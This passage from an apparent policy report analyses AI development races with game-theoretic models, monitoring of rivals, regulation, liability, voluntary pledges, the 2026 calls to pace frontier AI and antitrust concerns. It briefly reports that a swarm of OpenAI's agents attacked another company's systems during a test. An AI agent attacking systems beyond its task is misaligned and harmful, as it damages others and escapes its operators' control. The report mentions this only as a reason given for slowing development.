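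Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, show in the most detail when one game turns into another. Their model has four variables: the gap in capability between two states, the winner's advantage, the harm from uncontrolled superintelligence, and uncertainty about whether anyone can build it. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, as in the illustration, but racing against a state that pauses improves the odds of winning without guaranteeing it. A state that pauses can therefore sometimes prevent a reckless rival from winning.

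Depending on the variables, the states end up in one of four "worlds". In Preemption both race, and in Safe Harmony both pause. In Trust either outcome is stable. In Subversion the leader pauses and the laggard races. For two equally capable states, the formulas in the paper's appendix give these approximate ranges for the cost of catastrophe, measured against a safe win worth 1:

| Setting | Preemption | Trust | Safe Harmony |
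|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (0.1) | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, higher uncertainty (0.2) | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | Above 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the prize, low uncertainty (0.1) | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | Above 5.9 |

Subversion can occur only when the states are unequal. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice, with the other settings as in the first row. At a cost between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard races anyway. The leader still wins about 62% of the time. Pausing is rational for the leader, but it leaves a real chance that the reckless laggard will build superintelligence.

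The 15% figure is a judgement based on surveys that asked AI researchers how likely very bad outcomes are but did not measure the risk of racing. The model's assumptions also favor pausing, because a state that pauses can still win and never causes a catastrophe when it does. In the model, the states choose only once.

Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, which would move the world towards a stable moratorium. They cite opinion polls, expert statements, several governments' safety institutes and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety. This evidence is weaker than it looks. As Arbel and Tokson note, President Trump rescinded the order soon after taking office, and his administration then published an AI plan called "Winning the Race". A government can also be concerned about AI and still be unwilling to stop building it.

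Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, replace the single choice with a continuous one, in which two firms see each other's capability and adjust their speed at every moment. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, a disaster may end both firms' profits. The firms can avoid this by "pacing", or advancing only as fast as safety research.

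The result depends on the effective hazard, which summarizes how quickly racing leads to disaster. Suppose a firm's own development at full speed raises its profits at a rate of 2, a rival's lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety advances at half of top speed. Pacing together then costs each firm 0.5 in profit growth, half of 2 − 1. A firm that paces while its rival races loses 1, half of 2.

- If the hazard is below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not.
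- From 0.5 to 1, both are equilibria.
- Above 1, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not, because a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing.

At a hazard of 0.5, the firms are equally well off pacing together or racing together. So whenever both would rather pace, pacing can last, and the firms don't face a prisoner's dilemma. Below 0.5, both prefer to race. The model counts only lost profits as the cost of a disaster, so the firms' customers and neighbours may not share that preference, and a race can be dangerous to the public even when neither firm regrets it.

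### When rivals can see each other's progress

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can sustain restraint partly because they notice quickly when a rival abandons it. In another version, new capabilities stay hidden until a firm deploys them, so a firm can race in secret and build a lead before its rival responds. Pacing then fails at low hazards whatever the delay, survives at intermediate hazards only if the delay is short enough, and is possible at high hazards with any delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting an outside evaluator track their unreleased models.

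Armstrong and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion, which they called "the curse of too much information". For two teams at full enmity, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Maximum capability 1 | Maximum capability 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 33% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% |

When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the second team. At full enmity, a lead of 0.9 allows a safety level of 0.9, but a lead of 0.2 allows only 0.2, because the second team could otherwise win by taking less care. In this model, the race is always safest when teams do not know where they stand, because they cannot adjust their risks to a close contest. But if teams know their own capabilities, sharing them can make the race safer when enmity and the maximum capability are both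 low. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, an effect their model leaves out.

The two results differ mainly because of timing and the kind of information. Armstrong's teams learn how close the race is, but they choose a safety level only once, so none can respond to a rival that breaks a promise. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep choosing, and they learn whether the other firm is still holding back. Knowing that a rival is close can encourage a developer to cut corners, but the developer can be discouraged from doing so if it knows it would quickly notice any cheating. In practice, the same test results may reveal both how close a rival is and whether it is still holding back.

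A modest improvement in monitoring could do harm where a large one would help. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that can permanently stop racing but learn of each other's decision only after a delay. Each worries that its rival may never stop, and in one example a firm sees only about an 8% chance that its rival would ever be willing to. If news takes more than about 2.3 periods to arrive on average, both firms can agree to stop immediately, because waiting for proof that the other has stopped is too dangerous. With delays between about 0.6 and 2.3 periods, each prefers to wait for proof, and they race until disaster. With shorter delays, a firm finds it worthwhile to stop first and expect its rival to follow.

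States also have reason to resist monitoring because inspectors may learn military secrets. *The Manhattan Trap* takes this problem from research on arms control but considers it manageable for superintelligence, because a project would need enormous data centres that rivals could see from outside. This would help a state judge whether its rival was racing, but not exactly how close it was to success. The paper concedes that control would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed far less computing power.

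## Regulation, markets and self-organizing as solutions

De Neufville and Baum take three kinds of solution from the social science literature: government regulation, private markets and community self-organizing, in which the parties make and enforce their own rules. They think each can help with some AI problems but none is likely to deal with all of them, so a mix of solutions that work in different ways and at different scales may be better than a single one. Any solution also has to take into account how open developers are about their technology.

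Few people would dispute a conclusion this cautious. The harder matter is which remedy suits which problem.

### Ostrom's alternative to the state and the market

Writers on overused pastures and fisheries long recommended either government control or private ownership. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom argued in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that users can often manage a shared resource themselves, and she later shared the Nobel prize in economics for her work on the subject. De Neufville's summaries do not mention her, but the division into regulation, markets and self-organizing follows the contrast she made familiar.

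One of Ostrom's cases is Törbel, a Swiss village whose rules of 1517 barred anyone from sending more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. Cows were easy to count, and the official who fined cheats kept half of each fine. Ostrom found that such arrangements lasted where it was clear who could use the resource, where users had a say in the rules and monitored one another, and where penalties started small. It also helped if the government let users organise, and large resources needed small groups nested inside bigger ones. This nesting resembles de Neufville and Baum's idea of working at different scales.

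Ostrom also showed how a regulator can fail. In one of her examples, a herder gains 1 unit by overgrazing, whatever the other herder does, and the government fines overgrazers 2. Suppose officials judge each herder correctly with probability *q* and otherwise fine the innocent or spare the guilty. Overgrazing then raises a herder's expected fine by 2*q* − 2(1 − *q*), or 4*q* − 2, which outweighs the gain of 1 only if officials are right more than 75% of the time. An AI regulator could plausibly be less accurate than that, because judging whether a company tested a model well enough is much harder than counting a herder's animals.

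### Government regulation

A government can change the payoffs by fining haste. In the prisoner's dilemma between two developers, haste scored one point more than care whatever the rival did, so the fine would have to exceed one point to make care the better choice. A smaller fine can still help in the trust dilemma, where half a point lowers how confident a developer must be in its rival's care, for care to be its own better choice, from two-thirds to one-half.

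Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It can evaluate a model, restrict its sale in the EU or order its withdrawal, and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Suppose a company with a turnover of €40 billion expects the Commission to catch one breach in four. The maximum fine is €1.2 billion, so the expected fine for a breach is at most €300 million, and a breach worth more than that would still be profitable if fines were the only penalty. Losing its European customers could cost the company far more.

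Developers may move to avoid a national or regional rule. A company can't escape the EU's AI Act by moving its headquarters, because the Act covers anyone who puts a model on the EU market. But a developer can keep its best model out of Europe, and the Act exempts much of the research and testing done before a model goes on sale. The Act therefore has less control over a race that takes place inside laboratories.

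Foreign rivals are a more serious limit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead those in authoritarian states, above all China. By his reasoning, a six-month lead would allow six months of delay in total, after which unrestrained projects would pull ahead. He wants to protect the lead with export controls while the United States seeks an understanding with China. In November he welcomed White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is useful because both sides want to avoid misunderstandings, but it doesn't give either of them a reason to slow down.

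Regulators may also act in the wrong places. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, cite the "double-bind problem", in which nobody can predict a technology's effects until people use it, and by then it is hard to control. They add that heavy regulation is harder on start-ups than on big companies.

Requiring developers to supply the missing information would partly address the problem. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a way to pace frontier development as a whole. Embedded evaluators are outside inspectors with nearly the same access as employees. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. They would make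 officials more likely to judge a company correctly, though Amodei has an obvious interest in rules that his own company already finds easy to follow.

### Private markets

Markets can reward companies for taking care without a government ordering it. Askell and colleagues explain that if buyers know how safe a product is and prefer safer ones, a company loses sales and reputation by selling a dangerous one. They doubt that buyers of AI know enough for this to work well. Customers can't inspect AI systems themselves, just as they can't inspect aviation software, and it is difficult to explain why a neural network made a particular decision.

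Even with better information, the market would not account for harm to people who are not customers. In 2018 Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 cars over a possible brake fault. A driver might have paid extra for reliable brakes, but the pedestrians the fault also endangered had no part in the sale. Economists call such harm to third parties a negative externality.

Suppose an AI company could run a $3 million test that would remove a 1% chance of an accident. The accident would do $100 million of damage to the company's customers and $900 million to other people. Well-informed customers would pay at most $1 million more for the safer product, because that is their expected loss, so the company would skip the test. If the law made the company pay for all the damage, its expected loss would be $10 million and it would run the test.

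Liability of this kind works only if the company can pay. A company with assets of $150 million can lose no more than that in the accident, so its expected loss is $1.5 million. Even with the $1 million from customers, the test isn't worth its cost. Compulsory insurance could restore the incentive, because an insurer that had to cover the full $1 billion would charge a company that skipped the test about $10 million more. But insurers need some basis for estimating the risk, and none could pay for a global catastrophe.

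Amodei and one of his critics, the independent commentator Mowshowitz, agree that liability is necessary but not sufficient. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei says that companies should be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with an AI safety law. Mowshowitz supports this but thinks liability alone is not enough because the incentives are misaligned.

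Companies also compete for staff. Amodei tells recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and he calls this a "Race to the Top". Mowshowitz likes the effect but points out that applicants may exaggerate their enthusiasm to get a job. He also objects that Anthropic gets its rivals to improve on safety by staying near the front of the race to superintelligence, which encourages them to race as well.

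Investors' reactions provide some evidence from outside the companies. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and a delay of at least six weeks in the main training of its next model. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, cites Reuters as reporting that the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading. They should have fallen if investors cared only about speed. The rise suggests that modest restraint need not frighten investors away, although it covers only one morning, a week after the shares had dipped below their offer price, and some buyers may have been hoping for a law that would slow Anthropic's rivals too.

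### Pledges and punishment

Community self-organizing changes what each party expects from the others. In their 2019 paper, Askell and colleagues propose four ways to strengthen trust and the other factors that favour cooperation. Companies and others could correct harmful misconceptions about AI development, collaborate on shared research and engineering problems, open more of their work to oversight, and reward companies that keep to safety standards. Oversight mostly builds trust, and rewards reduce the advantage of cheating. Askell and colleagues assume, as a worst case, that companies care only about profit, but they warn that such assumptions can be self-fulfilling. A company that expects its rivals to be ruthless has less reason to restrain itself.

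Han and colleagues asked what happens when companies can make binding promises. In their model, two developers race for a prize. Taking risks makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, but may cause a disaster that wipes out its winnings. Leaving aside small earnings along the way, the paper's settings give these average payoffs per round when the risk of disaster is 50%:

| A developer's payoff | Rival is safe | Rival takes risks |
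|---|---|---|
| **It is safe** | 50 | 0 |
| **It takes risks** | 75 | 37.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a penalty for taking risks would help. If the chance of disaster is only 20%, though, two risk-takers get 60 each, more than the 50 they get by being safe, so punishing them would leave both worse off. At this speed, developers in the model take risks against their joint interest when the chance of disaster is between about 33% and 78%, so a regulator that punishes all risk-taking needs to know whether the chance is above or below 33%.

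A pledge avoids this difficulty. Developers can promise each other to be safe, and only one that breaks its promise faces a penalty. If a developer's rival will be safe only under a pledge, then at a 50% risk the developer gets 37.5 by refusing and 50 by promising, minus whatever it uses up in making the agreement. At a 20% risk, it does better to refuse. Developers therefore commit to safety when it benefits them, and no one else has to estimate the risk. Han and colleagues found that pledges with penalties led to good outcomes in every kind of short race they considered.

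The penalty reduces the cheat's speed. In one version, the honest developer gives up 0.3 of its own speed to take 1 from the cheat, which leaves the honest developer at 0.7 and the cheat at 0.5. In another, the honest developer loses as much speed as it takes away, so it stops while the cheat continues at 0.5. Some developers may also free ride again by keeping their own promises but leaving the punishment to others. An outside institution can solve both problems, and Han and colleagues suggest the EU or the United Nations.

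As in other race models, only the developers' payoffs count here, and the people who would suffer in a disaster are not asked to make any pledges. Voluntary agreements protect the participants from one another much better than they protect outsiders from harm the participants cause.

### The calls to pace frontier AI

The companies had the chance to try this in 2026. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, but set no date or speed. One signatory, Thinking Machines' chief scientist John Schulman, wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. Axios' *AI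 labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) also reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had discussed the need to pace AI with White House officials.

Amodei went further on 12 September. His first essay called for slower progress in capabilities, because AI was increasingly building its own successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company's systems during a test. He asked every frontier company to accept embedded evaluators, companies in democracies to coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments to seek agreement with authoritarian states. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the essay within nine hours, though Hassabis added that the details still needed work.

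On 29 September six AI companies signed a narrower, voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight and says that the White House was considering making them binding. The accord should make it easier to see whether companies keep their promises, but it does little to slow AI development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord also lacks the penalty included in Han and colleagues' model.

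Anthropic's self-imposed 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require of every company. Collective action theory would predict roughly this, since a company that waits alone bears the whole burden while its rivals keep moving. Fudenberg and Koh found that profit-seeking firms can sometimes hold each other to a safe pace without a government, but only if the danger to their own profits is large enough.

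### Competition law and the incumbents

A company can slow down by itself without breaking competition law, but an agreement between competitors to slow down together is riskier because US antitrust law is especially strict with rivals who agree to limit supply. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) argued in June that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. Amodei concedes that some useful kinds of coordination would need government support.

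Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes a lawsuit by AI users from California and Florida against Google, SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic. The users allege that the four companies broke antitrust law when they agreed in public to slow down. The plaintiffs, who sued in September according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), argue that paying subscribers could lose out. A few approving posts on social media seem a weak basis for alleging an illegal agreement. But as the complaint illustrates, customers may want faster progress even when the public would benefit from slower progress, and private lawsuits can push companies in either direction.

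US officials have not made clear how far AI companies can cooperate without breaking antitrust law. In February 2026 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on new guidance about collaboration between competitors. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, replied that such collaboration can help competition in AI. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that in April the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, told a conference that he wanted the United States to be an AI giant without companies breaking the rules on sharing information. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) shows contributors still debating in November whether existing law can accommodate safety cooperation or companies need clearer guidance.

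Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Their suspicion is reasonable, because an agreement among leading companies to develop more slowly could also let them spend less and keep prices up, which would solve a collective action problem for the companies at their customers' expense. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous but asks why the head of the company in the lead should set the pace. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. Otherwise, he said, their proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to bend regulation in their favor.

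Anthropic's delay partly answers Sacks, since it gives up some time without binding anyone else, but it doesn't answer Karpf. A leading company can sincerely fear an accident and also profit from rules that stop others from catching up, so the design of the rules matters more than the motive. A waiting period for only the most capable models mainly burdens the leading companies, while an expensive licence for every developer would burden newcomers most. A law could also avoid the antitrust problem, because companies wouldn't have to agree with each other on how fast to develop AI if the law set the same limit for all of them.

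### Matching remedies to situations

No government can impose a speed limit on AI development across the United States, China and the European Union, so the three would have to organise themselves. *In search of a global governance mechanism for Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), an article in *Global Public Policy and Governance*, approaches worldwide rules for AI from a collective action perspective. Ostrom's shared pasture is an imperfect comparison because one country's use of an AI model leaves no less for the others, although they could use up their common margin of safety. Three parties are few enough to bargain, but Ostrom's villagers could also see each other's cows and had an official to fine cheats. The three powers would need other ways to monitor each other and penalise violations.

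Within a country there are more options. The table pairs each type of situation with the remedy that seems to suit it best.

| Situation | Most suitable remedy | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination problem, such as a common data format | Self-organizing | A place to settle on one choice |
| Trust dilemma | Self-organizing with outside monitoring | Quick evidence that others are keeping their word |
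| Prisoner's dilemma between companies | Regulation, or pledges with penalties | An expected penalty larger than the gain from haste |
| Club good, such as a paid online model | Private market | Buyers who can judge quality, and no serious harm to others |
| Accident that harms outsiders | Liability with compulsory insurance | A culprit the courts can identify and damage an insurer can cover |
| Safety that depends on the weakest developer | Regulation, with help for the laggard | Rules that reach every dangerous developer |
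| Safety discovery that takes only one good laboratory | Public funding | A government that gains enough to pay |
| Race between states | Self-organizing between governments | Inspection, and a credible response to cheating |

Pacing frontier AI falls under several rows of the table. Evaluators can help companies trust each other, but they won't restrain a company that would rather race even if it trusted the others. A national law can restrain that company, but not a foreign rival.

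The remedies can also interfere with each other. A law that protected every compliant company from lawsuits would weaken liability, which is why Amodei opposes such protection. Strict antitrust enforcement could stop companies from making the pledges that Han and colleagues recommend, but a broad exemption from antitrust law could protect a cartel. Governments that want to combine these remedies will have to decide which agreements between rivals to allow, and then check that the companies stay within them.
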